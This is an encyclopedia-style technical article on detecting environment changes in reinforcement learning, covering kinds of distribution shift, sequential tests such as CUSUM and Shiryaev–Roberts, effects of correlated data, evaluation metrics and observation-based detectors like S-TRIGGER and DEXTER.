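# Environment change detection in reinforcement learning

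## What can change in an agent's environment

Environment change detection in reinforcement learning is the problem of recognizing, from the data an agent gathers as it acts, that its environment has started to behave differently. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its standard algorithms assume that the environment's rules are fixed. If an agent runs for months or years, those rules will probably change, and often nobody will tell it when. Yet most methods for learning one task after another assume that the tasks are given in advance, with clear boundaries between them, according to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Change-point detection is one way to work without those boundaries. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes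 it as a way to adapt to shifts in reward or dynamics that happen without warning.

### States, observations, actions and rewards

One example of an agent is a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. The state of the world at each moment includes where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and which parcel it is carrying. The robot receives an observation, here a camera image, rather than the state itself, and chooses an action, here a command to its wheels. The world then moves to a new state, and the robot receives a numerical reward, perhaps 10 for leaving a parcel at the drop-off point and a small penalty for every second on the way. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π.

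The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, and not on how the agent got there. Where the agent cannot read the state directly, the model needs an observation function O(o | s) as well, the probability of observation o in state s. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a review of learning in changing environments, set out the agent's goal in these terms. It should find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time t is the discounted sum of later rewards:

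Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

A task is one fixed setting of O, T and R. When any of them changes, the agent faces a new task.

### Three kinds of change

*Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath et al., 2024) divides task changes into changes in the input distribution, the transition function and the reward function. The delivery robot can encounter all three. If the building gets new lamps, the same corridor produces a different image, so O changes. If the floor is polished and the wheels slip, the same command from the same spot moves the robot less far, so T changes. If the drop-off point moves from reception to the mail room, only R changes. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied et al., 2022) uses the same division. Its example of changed dynamics is a cart balancing a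 pole whose length changes.

"Input distribution" is a wider term than "observation function". A robot that starts its day on another floor receives other images through the same camera under the same lamps. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by writing one step of interaction as a product:

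p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

In their definition, a shift requires a change in the mechanism behind at least one factor. The first factor counts as a separate mechanism only at the start of an episode, when it gives the initial state. The third covers changes in how the machine executes its policy, for instance when new hardware rounds the network's numbers more coarsely. They count lighting as part of the state, so only a change to the camera itself alters the observation function. If the state covers just the robot and its parcels, as above, lighting belongs to the observation function O instead. Either convention works, but a claim that a detector catches "observation changes" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the paper uses.

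Different kinds of change affect different data streams. The table below is for an agent whose policy stays fixed. "Transition errors" are the differences between the next observation and a learned model's prediction of it, and "reward errors" are the same for reward.

| What changes | Observations | Transition errors | Reward errors | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation function (new lamps) | Shift at once | Rise, if the model predicts images | May rise, because the model's inputs are unfamiliar | Falls if the policy no longer suits the images |
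| Transition function (slipping wheels) | Shift only as the robot ends up in different places | Rise wherever the wheels slip | Change little in familiar places | Usually falls |
| Reward function (moved drop-off point) | No trace | No trace | Rise at the old and new drop-off points | Changes as the altered rewards come in |

Steinparz and colleagues give evidence for two of these entries. Their agent walks through a simulated world and collects red and green items, one colour worth +1 and the other −1. When they swapped the rewards, the error of the agent's reward model rose. When they changed the colours of the items and the background, the error of the model that predicts the next observation rose, with somewhat more noise. They attribute the extra noise to images being harder to predict than a single number.

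### Why observations do not reveal a change in reward

The two "no trace" entries follow from a short calculation. Suppose the policy picks its action from the current observation. The probability of a whole run of observations and actions is then the sum, over all the sequences of hidden states that could lie behind it, of

p(s₀) · O(o₀ | s₀) · π(a₀ | o₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · O(o₁ | s₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · …

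The reward function R does not appear in the product, so changing it does not affect the distribution of observations as long as the policy does not respond to reward. A detector that uses only observations will therefore raise alarms at exactly its false-alarm rate, however much data it has. Dick and colleagues make this point for a random policy, but it holds for any frozen policy, including a very good one. For example, if the robot's policy is frozen and it stops receiving reward for carrying parcels to reception, it will still carry them there past the same doors.

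An observation detector could catch the change in reward if a visible marker, such as a painted square on the floor, moved with the drop-off point, because the robot's images would change too. The images also shift once the robot's policy adjusts to the missing reward and the robot starts to visit other rooms. The detector may then raise an alarm, but late and in response to the robot's new behaviour.

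### When a changed camera looks like changed wheels

Observation and dynamics are less clearly separate than the table suggests. Wibowo and colleagues give an example with two positions, left and right. Before the change, the camera is accurate and 70% of episodes begin with the agent on the left. Afterwards, 30% begin there and the camera swaps the two sides. The agent observes "left" with probability 0.7 in both cases, so the starting observations don't reveal that two mechanisms have changed. The swap becomes detectable only when the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

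An agent may not be able to tell which change occurred. For example, a robot at position x relative to the centre line of a corridor normally moves to x + a when it takes action a. If its camera is mirrored, the camera reports −x, so the reported position moves by −a. If the steering wires are crossed instead, the robot itself moves by −a and the camera reports its position correctly. When the robot is as likely to start at x as at −x, both faults produce the same sequences of observations and actions with the same probabilities, so no statistic computed from those sequences can distinguish them. Rewards sometimes can. If the robot is rewarded for reaching a drop-off point at x = 3, the camera reports that point at −3 when mirrored, but at 3 when only the wires are crossed.

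Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, call a change "latent and confounded" when the same observations fit several explanations and the agent has to keep the rival hypotheses open. The labels researchers give their experiments can also be ambiguous. Steinparz and colleagues, for example, rotate the agent's images by 90 degrees and describe the result as a shift in the dynamics. An alarm is still correct when the source of a change is unclear, but the right repair depends on the source. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying an unknown source from data as an open problem.

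### A learning policy shifts its own data

Unlike an image classifier, a reinforcement learning policy helps to produce its own inputs. As Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*, every action affects the next state and so the data that follow. In its first week, the delivery robot wanders through every corridor. A month later, it has learned the route and sees little except the stretch between the loading bay and reception. The distribution of its images has changed greatly even though the building has not.

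*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change, using terms from the study of data streams. In virtual drift, the inputs change but the best response to any given input stays the same. In real drift, the same input calls for a different response, as when a robot that earned reward for touching an object is later punished for touching it. An agent that is still learning produces mostly virtual drift, even in a stationary environment. Wibowo and colleagues exclude this drift by not counting updates to the policy's parameters as a shift. They also don't count the movement of obstacles at one cell per step under a fixed rule, however much the scene varies, but they do count a switch to two cells per step.

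The definition does not provide a test for change. If the model were perfect, monitoring transition errors instead of visited states would remove the policy's effect, because T(s′ | s, a) already takes the action as given. But a learned model is accurate where data were plentiful. Cossu and colleagues describe a "zoom-in" form of virtual drift, in which the data concentrate in a region that was rare before, so the model fits badly although the underlying rule is the same. For example, a robot that begins to use a back corridor can show rising transition errors even though the floor has not changed. As a precaution, Dick and colleagues switch their test off for the first 50,000 steps on a new task, while the policy changes fastest, and they recommend learning algorithms that alter the policy in small steps. A real change during those 50,000 steps goes unnoticed until the test resumes.

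### Pace, cause and harm

Khetarpal and colleagues classify changing environments by scope and driver. The scope is the list of components that change, drawn from the states, the actions, the reward, transition and observation functions, and the set of possible observations. The driver is the cause of the change. Passive change happens independently of what the agent does, as when the lamps are new, while active change depends on the agent's behaviour, as when the robot's driving wears down its tyres. A hybrid driver mixes the two, and a stationary driver means no change in expectation. Active change is difficult for a detector because the policy and the environment change together, which worsens the confusion described in the previous section.

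Theorists restrict the pace of change because arbitrary change would leave nothing consistent to learn from. A piecewise stationary function stays constant between change points. A Lipschitz function f may drift, but only at a bounded speed: |f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| ≤ C|t − t′| for every input i and some constant C. Detection delay can be counted from a change point, but drift has no single moment from which to count it. Pace also affects learning. PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small increments, kept up when Steinparz and colleagues inverted the rewards gradually over a million steps, but its performance suffered when they inverted them abruptly at the same interval.

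Some changes recur. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a taxi for which traffic and demand change every day between the morning rush, lunchtime and the evening. An agent that trains only on the current period tends to overwrite what it learned for the others. One can also model such an environment as unchanging, with the time or the current task as a hidden part of the state. For changes in T and R, the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, and under the second, detection becomes inference about a hidden variable.

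Whether a change does damage is a separate matter from how large it is. New lamps may alter every pixel and leave deliveries on time, while a moved drop-off point alters no pixel and ruins them. Birkbeck, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *CHIRPs*, measure harm by what the old task's best policy loses in the new task:

(best return − return of the old policy) / (best return − worst return)

All three returns refer to the new task. A score of 0 means the old policy is still optimal, and 1 means no policy could do worse. Computing the score requires trained policies for every task, so a distance between the two tasks' distributions of next states and rewards serves as a stand-in that is easier to compute. Across 10,500 variants of a small grid world, this distance had a correlation of 0.875 with the score. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with degraded sensors and actuators, the correlation fell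 to 0.60. The size of a change is therefore a usable guide to its harm, though a rough one for the robot-arm tasks.

How much harm a change does also depends on the learning algorithm. Wibowo and colleagues trained several algorithms on a grid and changed one component after 250 episodes, with five runs per condition. When the obstacles began to move, the average success rate of DQN, which learns a value for each action, fell from 0.96 to 0.80, and that of PPO fell from 0.73 to 0.46. When the agent's field of view shifted by one cell, DQN fell from 0.96 to 0.44, while PPO rose from 0.73 to 0.76. Some changes do no harm yet because, as *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) notes, a changed component can produce exactly the same trajectories as before under the current policy.

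### What an alarm is for

A lifelong learner, an agent that meets many tasks in one lifetime without a reset, uses an alarm to decide which policy to run and train. In the scheme of Dick and colleagues, the agent responds to an alarm by setting its current policy aside and checking whether an earlier task has returned. If one has, the agent recalls the policy for that task; otherwise it starts a new one. A missed change lets the new task overwrite a policy that may be needed again, and a false alarm can split one task's data between two policies that each learn more slowly. Some changes don't require a new policy. Birkbeck and colleagues group tasks that are close under their distance measure and use one policy for each group, so a robot whose drop-off point moves one door down the corridor might keep training its existing policy.

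## Sequential tests and the trade-off between delay and false alarms

A detector that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but reacts later when the environment does change. Sequential analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with data that arrive one at a time, provides ways to calculate how much delay is needed for a given level of protection against false alarms. Its tests need only a stream of numbers, such as the transition errors of the delivery robot's learned model. In most of the examples below, these errors are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 1. Their mean is 0 on the old floor and 1 on the polished one.

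### One test and a thousand tests

A hypothesis test is a rule for choosing between a null hypothesis, here that the floor is the same as before, and an alternative. Its false positive rate α is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and its power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. If α is 0.001, a test on a single error rejects the null hypothesis if the error exceeds 3.09, and has a power of 2% against the polished floor. A test on the average of 25 errors rejects it if the average exceeds 0.62, and has a power of 97%, but the robot needs 25 steps to collect the errors.

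A lifelong agent also has to keep testing. As Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explain, k independent tests produce at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

For 1,000 independent tests at α = 0.001, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 63%. A robot that runs one such test per step should expect about a thousand false alarms over a million steps.

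The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each of the k tests at level α/k. It is very conservative when the tests overlap, and it requires k in advance, but a lifelong agent keeps testing indefinitely. Other schemes divide α unevenly among the tests, but with no limit on the number of tests, almost nothing is left for the later ones. Change detection methods therefore usually limit how often false alarms happen instead of trying to prevent them entirely. The usual measure is the average run length to false alarm, the mean number of steps before a detector raises an alarm when nothing changes.

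A test that checks each error separately has an average run length of 10,000 if its threshold is 3.72. On the polished floor, an error exceeds 3.72 with probability 0.0033, so the alarm takes about 300 steps on average. The test is slow because it doesn't combine evidence across errors. Twenty errors in a row near 1 are strong evidence of a change, but they don't trigger an alarm because each one is far below the threshold.

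### CUSUM

Let f₀ be the probability density of the errors before the change and f₁ the density after it. The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly one error x favours f₁:

Z = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

For Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ, Z = μx − μ²/2. With μ = 1, an error of 1.9 gives Z = 1.4, which is evidence for a change, and an error of −0.4 gives Z = −0.9, which is evidence against one. The tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) bases its account of CUSUM on the average of Z, which is negative before the change and positive after it. The average after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how different the two distributions are. For these Gaussians, D = μ²/2.

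If the robot knew that any change must have come at step k, it could add up Z from step k onwards and raise an alarm once the sum was large. Since it doesn't know k, it considers every k and takes the largest sum. A short recursion computes this maximum:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), with W₀ = 0, and an alarm when Wₙ ≥ h

Resetting the sum to zero works because, once the sum is negative, starting again at the next step always gives a larger total. For example, if the detector subtracts 0.5 from each error before adding it, errors of 0.2, −0.4, 1.9, 0.8 and 1.6 produce sums of 0, 0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.8. The detector stores only the current sum between steps.

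E. S. Page proposed this test, CUSUM, for quality control in 1954. It resembles Abraham Wald's earlier sequential probability ratio test, which adds up the same Z but stops at either of two boundaries, one for each hypothesis. CUSUM never stops to accept the null hypothesis, because a change could still occur later. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) notes that with independent data, no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average than Wald's, whichever hypothesis is true.

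Page designed CUSUM as a practical scheme and did not prove it optimal. In 1971, Gary Lorden defined the optimal detector as the one with the shortest worst-case delay among all detectors with an average run length of at least γ. The worst case covers every possible change time and history before the change. Lorden proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches this minimum as γ grows, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM achieves it exactly for every γ above 1. Both results assume independent observations and known densities f₀ and f₁.

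### How long detection takes

Lorden's analysis also gives a first-order rule for the delay:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains the rule by measuring evidence in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. A run length of γ requires ln γ nats of evidence before the alarm, and each observation after the change adds D nats on average.

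For the polished floor, D = 0.5. With an average run length of 10,000, the delay is then 9.2/0.5, or about 18 steps, and with a run length of 1,000,000 it is about 28. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore adds only about nine steps. Small changes take far longer to detect, because D falls with the square of the shift. For a shift of 0.1, D = 0.005, and the rule gives a delay of about 1,840 steps at a run length of 10,000.

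The rule is accurate only for very long run lengths. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) solves the equations for CUSUM's delay numerically. The table compares those results with the rule and with the test that checks one error at a time, all at an average run length of 10,000.

| Shift in mean | D | Delay by the rule | Delay of CUSUM | Delay of single-error test |
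|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 | 605 | 6,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 184,000 | 5,637 | 9,600 |

The rule overstates the delay threefold for a shift of 0.1, and for a shift of 0.01 it predicts a delay longer than the run length itself. It assumes a threshold of ln 10,000, or 9.2, which guarantees the run length but is higher than necessary. When the shift is small, the sum moves so little at each step that it also takes a long time to reach the threshold when there has been no change, so a lower threshold is enough. For a shift of 0.1, Moustakides and colleagues needed a threshold of only 3.9. The resets at zero shorten the delay further by cancelling downward moves. For large shifts, the rule does predict well how much a longer run length adds to the delay. For a shift of 1, it predicts that increasing the run length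 from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 4.6 steps, and the computed delay rises from 10.25 to 14.83.

### When the new distribution is unknown

An agent can estimate f₀ from reference data, but it rarely knows f₁. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 adds x − 0.5 at each step. If the real shift is 0.4, the sum falls by 0.1 per step on average, and an alarm occurs only if noise pushes the sum over the threshold. If the real shift is 2, the sum rises by 1.5 per step on average, while a CUSUM designed for that shift would rise by 2.

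The generalised likelihood ratio test estimates the new distribution from the data. For every possible change time k, it finds the f₁ that best fits the observations since k, computes the log-likelihood ratio with that f₁, and raises an alarm if the largest result passes a threshold. For a Gaussian mean, the best-fitting shift is simply the average since k, and the test reduces to

max over k of |Sₙ − Sₖ| / √(n − k) ≥ b

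where Sₙ is the sum of the first n errors. Lorden showed that, for independent data from a common class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, this kind of test has the same first-order delay as a CUSUM that knows the shift. The cost is in memory and computation, since the test has no simple recursion and must revisit its history at every step. Limiting k to a recent window reduces the work, and a window of suitable length keeps the first-order guarantee. A mixture test, which averages the likelihood ratio over a prior distribution of possible shifts, has similar guarantees and the same cost.

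Running an ordinary CUSUM against the hardest-to-detect distribution in a set of plausible ones takes less computation than using the generalised likelihood ratio. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that it can also do significantly better for some shifts at moderate false alarm rates. The first-order guarantees are therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two methods at the run lengths an agent may use.

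One can also train a network to produce the score that CUSUM adds up. Itkin proves that, for independent data, a score's delay is about ln(average run length) divided by an information rate. This rate is at most D, and it reaches D only if the score is a rescaled and shifted log-likelihood ratio. Itkin applies this to detecting when a language model starts to produce false statements partway through a text, using features of each token (a word or piece of a word). At equal false alarm rates, a CUSUM based on the wrong assumption that the features were independent and Gaussian had a delay of 41 tokens. A linear classifier that scored each token separately, without accumulation, had a delay of 31, and a recurrent network had a delay of 11 to 13. CUSUM's optimality is thus little help if its densities are badly wrong. Itkin puts the theoretical minimum at 1.3 tokens, but this comes from the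 same poorly fitting Gaussian model, so it is a rough guide at best.

### Bayesian detection

Lorden's criterion makes no assumption about when changes happen. Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian approach, from the early 1960s, assumes that the change comes at each step with a known probability ρ, if it hasn't come already. The detector tracks the probability p that the change has happened. At each step it first allows for a new change, then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation x:

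q = p + (1 − p)ρ

new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q), where L = f₁(x)/f₀(x)

Shiryaev's test raises an alarm when p, the probability that the change has already happened given the data so far, passes a threshold. With independent data, this rule has the shortest mean delay of any detector with the same probability of a false alarm, which is an alarm before the change. This probability applies to the whole wait for the change, not to each step. In simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee with a change probability of ρ = 0.01 per step and a shift of 1, the mean delay was 6.9 steps at a false alarm probability of 12%, 13.9 steps at 0.56%, and 27.6 steps at 0.00056%.

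The prior probability of a change at each step, ρ, affects the delay as well as the data do. For a small false alarm probability α, the delay is about |ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|), so the detector reacts faster when ρ is larger. Even if the data carry almost no information, it eventually raises an alarm because enough time has passed. This is correct if ρ is accurate, but an agent that greatly overestimates ρ will raise many more false alarms than α specifies.

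If no trustworthy value of ρ is available, letting ρ shrink towards zero gives the Shiryaev–Roberts test. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change times instead of taking the largest. It is optimal when the change comes far in the future, after many false alarms and restarts of the test, and this setting describes a lifelong agent fairly well. Its advantage over CUSUM there is small. For a shift of 0.1 at a run length of 10,000, Moustakides and colleagues computed a delay of 516 steps in that setting, against 531 for CUSUM. By Lorden's worst-case measure, CUSUM was faster, at 605 steps against 684.

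Cooper and Meyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs*, argue that an alarm shortly before the change does little harm. They therefore penalise early alarms by how many steps early they are, rather than penalising them all equally. This suits cases where a change is certain to come and an early response is useful, but it suits the delivery robot less well if an alarm makes the robot abandon a policy that still works.

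Bayesian online change-point detection extends the approach to repeated changes and unknown distributions. It maintains a probability for every possible time since the last change, confusingly also called the run length. Each candidate run length has its own predictive model, fitted only to the data since the supposed change. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability its model gave to that observation. It also sets aside some probability for a change at the current step, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After a real change, the models with long histories predict badly, so probability shifts to shorter run lengths.

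Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, adapt the method to state transitions in an environment with a finite number of states. Each candidate, or forecaster, predicts the next state from the counts since its own start. If there are four possible states and one has come next 8 times out of 10, its predicted probability is (8 + 1)/(10 + 4), or 0.64. The detector declares a change when any later forecaster has more weight than the one that began at the last restart, and the agent can then restart its learning from there. They also prove that if a detector of this type has a probability of at most δ of raising a false alarm before the change, its expected delay is at least about ln(1/δ)/D, provided the stretch before the change is long. The formula has the same form as the first-order rule, with the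 false alarm probability in place of the run length.

### Correlated data

The thresholds so far assume independent observations, but an agent's observations rarely are. A robot that slips at one step is likely to be on the same slippery patch of floor at the next. Greenberg and Mannor recorded the rewards of a fixed policy in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and found correlations that lasted for hundreds of steps. The variance of the rewards also changed during an episode.

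Correlation between errors raises the false alarm rate because a hundred correlated errors contain less information than a hundred independent ones. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, the standard deviation of the average of 100 errors is about four times what the formula for independent errors predicts. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 0.001 then rejects about 23% of the time when nothing has changed.

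CUSUM has the same problem. A correlation of 0.5 triples the long-run variance of the sum, so the average run length grows like e^(h/3) instead of e^h. For a CUSUM designed for a shift of 1, a threshold that should give one false alarm per 10,000 steps gives about one per 100.

Raising the threshold restores the false alarm rate but slows detection. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) measures the slowdown for a chart that monitors the ratio of two quantities. In one setting, the mean time to detect a 1% fall in the ratio was 19.1 samples with independent data, 23.1 with weak autocorrelation (a coefficient of 0.1), and 59.7 with strong autocorrelation (0.7).

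One way to set the threshold is to resample whole episodes of reference data, which preserves the correlations within them. Another is to model the dependence. CUSUM still works if f₀ and f₁ give the probability of each observation conditional on everything before it. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe conditions under which the first-order rule then holds for dependent data, with D replaced by the long-run average evidence per step. In a Markov decision process with observable states, the conditional probability is the transition function, so the evidence from one step is

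ln( T₁(s′ | s, a) / T₀(s′ | s, a) )

where T₀ and T₁ are the transition functions before and after the change. The average depends on which states and actions the policy visits. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the delay therefore depends on the policy: the more information it produces per step, the sooner the alarm. A robot that rarely drives on the polished floor collects almost no evidence about it. The method also needs an accurate T₀, because the mistakes of a learned model can themselves be correlated.

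### AUROC, false positive rates and delay

Papers on detection in machine learning often measure how well an anomaly score separates changed samples from unchanged ones, rather than reporting run length or delay. The AUROC is the chance that a random changed sample scores higher than a random unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of unchanged samples that score above the threshold that 95% of changed samples exceed, so a lower value is better.

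AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on the order of the samples. Shuffling all the steps after a change would leave the AUROC the same, although the detection delay might be completely different. When the robot's errors shift by 1, CUSUM raises an alarm after 15 steps on average, with one false alarm per 10,000 steps, even though the same errors have an AUROC of 0.76 and an FPR95 of 74%, which would suggest a nearly useless detector.

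Another detector might recognise half of all changes immediately and never respond to the other half. If its scores for the missed changes look just like those for unchanged data, its AUROC is 0.75. The previous detector has almost the same AUROC, but it detects every change within a short time.

FPR95 also measures false alarms at the wrong threshold for continuous monitoring. An FPR95 of 1% would be excellent on most benchmarks, but a robot that raised an alarm every time a score crossed that threshold would have a false alarm about every 100 steps. If each step is tested separately, an average run length of 10,000 steps requires a false positive rate of 0.01%, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many changes the detector would still catch at that rate.

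Delay can also mislead if it leaves out the changes that a detector missed. Itkin reports a delay of 11 to 13 tokens for the recurrent network, but this covers only the onsets it caught, which were fewer than a third of the total. Including the missed onsets raises the delay to 56 to 66 tokens. The unit of the false alarm rate matters as much. Itkin's texts are about 120 tokens long, so a limit of one false alarm per 100 texts is about 120 times stricter than one per 100 tokens. Similarly, for an agent whose episodes last 120 steps, a limit of 1% per episode is about 120 times stricter than 1% per step.

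## Detecting changes from observations alone

An observation detector compares what the agent sees now with reference data the agent recorded before any change. It needs no reward signal, so it still works after deployment even if nobody is scoring the deliveries. It also needs no model of what each action does. It can react early because the delivery robot's first image under new lamps already looks different, whereas its return falls only after several late or failed deliveries.

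### Three anomaly scores

An anomaly score turns an observation x, or a list of features computed from it, into a number that is larger when x looks less like the reference data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far x is from the mean μ of the reference data, allowing for how much the features vary and how they vary together. If Σ is their covariance matrix, the score is

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

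Suppose the robot's features are the brightness of the ceiling and of the floor, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. An image in which both are one unit brighter than average scores 1.1. An image in which the ceiling is one unit brighter and the floor one unit darker scores 20, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is the same. If the features are Gaussian, the score follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to set a threshold. With two features, 0.1% of normal images score above 13.8.

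In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) applied this score to Atari games. They took features from the last hidden layer of the policy network, compressed them to 50 numbers, and fitted a mean and covariance for each action. An image's score was its distance to the nearest mean. Half the images in each test set were abnormal, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For a policy trained on Breakout, the score classified only 50.4% of images correctly when the abnormal ones came from another game, Asterix. A robust version, which fits the mean and covariance to the most compact subset of the reference data, reached 90.6% on the same test, but only 46.4% for a policy trained on Asterix when the abnormal images came from Space Invaders. The threshold allowed 5% of normal images to be classified as abnormal, an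 average of one false alarm per 20 normal images.

A single mean describes the data badly if the robot's images form two clusters, one at the loading bay and one at reception. The mean then falls between the clusters, where there may be no images at all. Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small bump K of width h on each of the n reference points. In d dimensions, the estimated density and the score are

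p(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

z = −log p(x)

This works for clusters of any shape, but Mittag and colleagues note that it performs worse as the number of dimensions grows or when h is poorly chosen. Raw camera images have thousands of dimensions, so they need compressing first.

An autoencoder learns the compression itself. It consists of an encoder f, which turns x into a short code, and a decoder g, which tries to recover x from the code. After training on reference data, the score is the reconstruction error:

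z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The assumption is that the network reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

### S-TRIGGER

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *S-TRIGGER*, used reconstruction errors to decide when an agent's vision model needs more training. The model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder produces a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Training keeps these distributions close to a fixed one, so decoding a random draw from the fixed distribution gives a plausible new image. One network can therefore both detect changes and generate images of places the agent has left. The method has four steps:

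1. The agent collects observations in its first environment and trains the VAE on them.
2. It computes reconstruction errors for two batches of observations and compares their means with Welch's t-test.
3. If the p-value is below 0.01, it rejects the hypothesis that the means are equal and declares a change.
4. The VAE generates images of the old environment, and the agent trains it on a mixture of these and new observations, so that it learns the new environment without forgetting the old one.

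For batches of N errors with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, Welch's test uses

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / N)

If the true means are equal, t follows Student's t distribution with about (N − 1)(s₁² + s₂²)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴) degrees of freedom. Unlike the standard t-test, Welch's version doesn't assume both batches have the same variance. For example, batches of ten with means of 1.0 and 1.5 and standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4 give |t| ≈ 3.5 and a p-value of about 0.004, so the agent would declare a change.

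Testing the VAE's reconstruction errors rather than the images detects only changes that affect how well the VAE reconstructs the images. If a room gains another obstacle of a familiar kind, the images change but the VAE can still reconstruct them, so the test raises no alarm. This is the intended behaviour for a vision model, but an alarm might still be necessary if a policy has to find a way around the obstacle.

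In the first experiment, the items the agent collects in a simple two-dimensional world changed from red to green. Over 5,000 repetitions, the test caught every change and was correct 99.5% of the time when nothing had changed. The second experiment used 100 sequences of three random mazes with different layouts, colours and sizes. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 99.8% for the first change of maze and 99.7% for the second. Recall, the share of changes caught, was 99.4% and 99.3%. After all three mazes, the VAE trained with generated images had about a quarter of the error on the first maze that a VAE trained only on each new maze in turn had.

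These tests were easier than the conditions a robot would face in use. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues created the transitions artificially, and the changes were abrupt. Half of the maze comparisons contained a change, whereas a lifelong agent would mostly compare batches from the same environment. The precision and recall for the first change of maze imply a false positive rate of about 0.18%. If only one comparison in a thousand contained a change, about 36% of alarms would be correct.

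The test also needs a lot of data. *Continual State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning using Generative Replay* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2018), an earlier paper on the first experiment, reports that each batch held ten values, each an average over 20 episodes. If these episodes were as long as the 500-step training episodes, a batch covered 100,000 steps. The training observations came from a random policy, and the test observations were also collected randomly, so the experiments don't show how often a learning policy would trigger the test.

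### Faults that are correlated in time

Red items turning green are easy to detect in a single image, but a smudge on a lens may make each image only slightly wrong, in the same way every time. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because they mostly used noise independent from step to step, or changes with no pattern in time, such as altered gravity. A detector can catch these by checking each step separately, but real faults often persist, so their errors are correlated across steps.

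Their own tests contain noise from the start, and the agent learns its policy with that noise present. At a random moment, the noise becomes correlated while its magnitude stays the same:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here εₜ is independent noise, and φ sets the strength of the correlation. A second version replaces Yₜ₋₁ with Yₜ₋₂, so the correlation links every second step. If the noise affects only the observations, a detector that examines them one at a time has almost no evidence of the change.

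The detector DEXTER computes many statistics from the last ten values of each observation dimension, including medians, numbers of peaks and autocorrelations. It passes these to an isolation forest, a collection of random trees that split the reference data until each point is alone. Unusual points take fewer splits to isolate, so they get a higher anomaly score. DEXTER averages the scores over all dimensions. A variant, DEXTER+C, uses CUSUM to accumulate the scores over time, with a target of false alarms in 1% of episodes.

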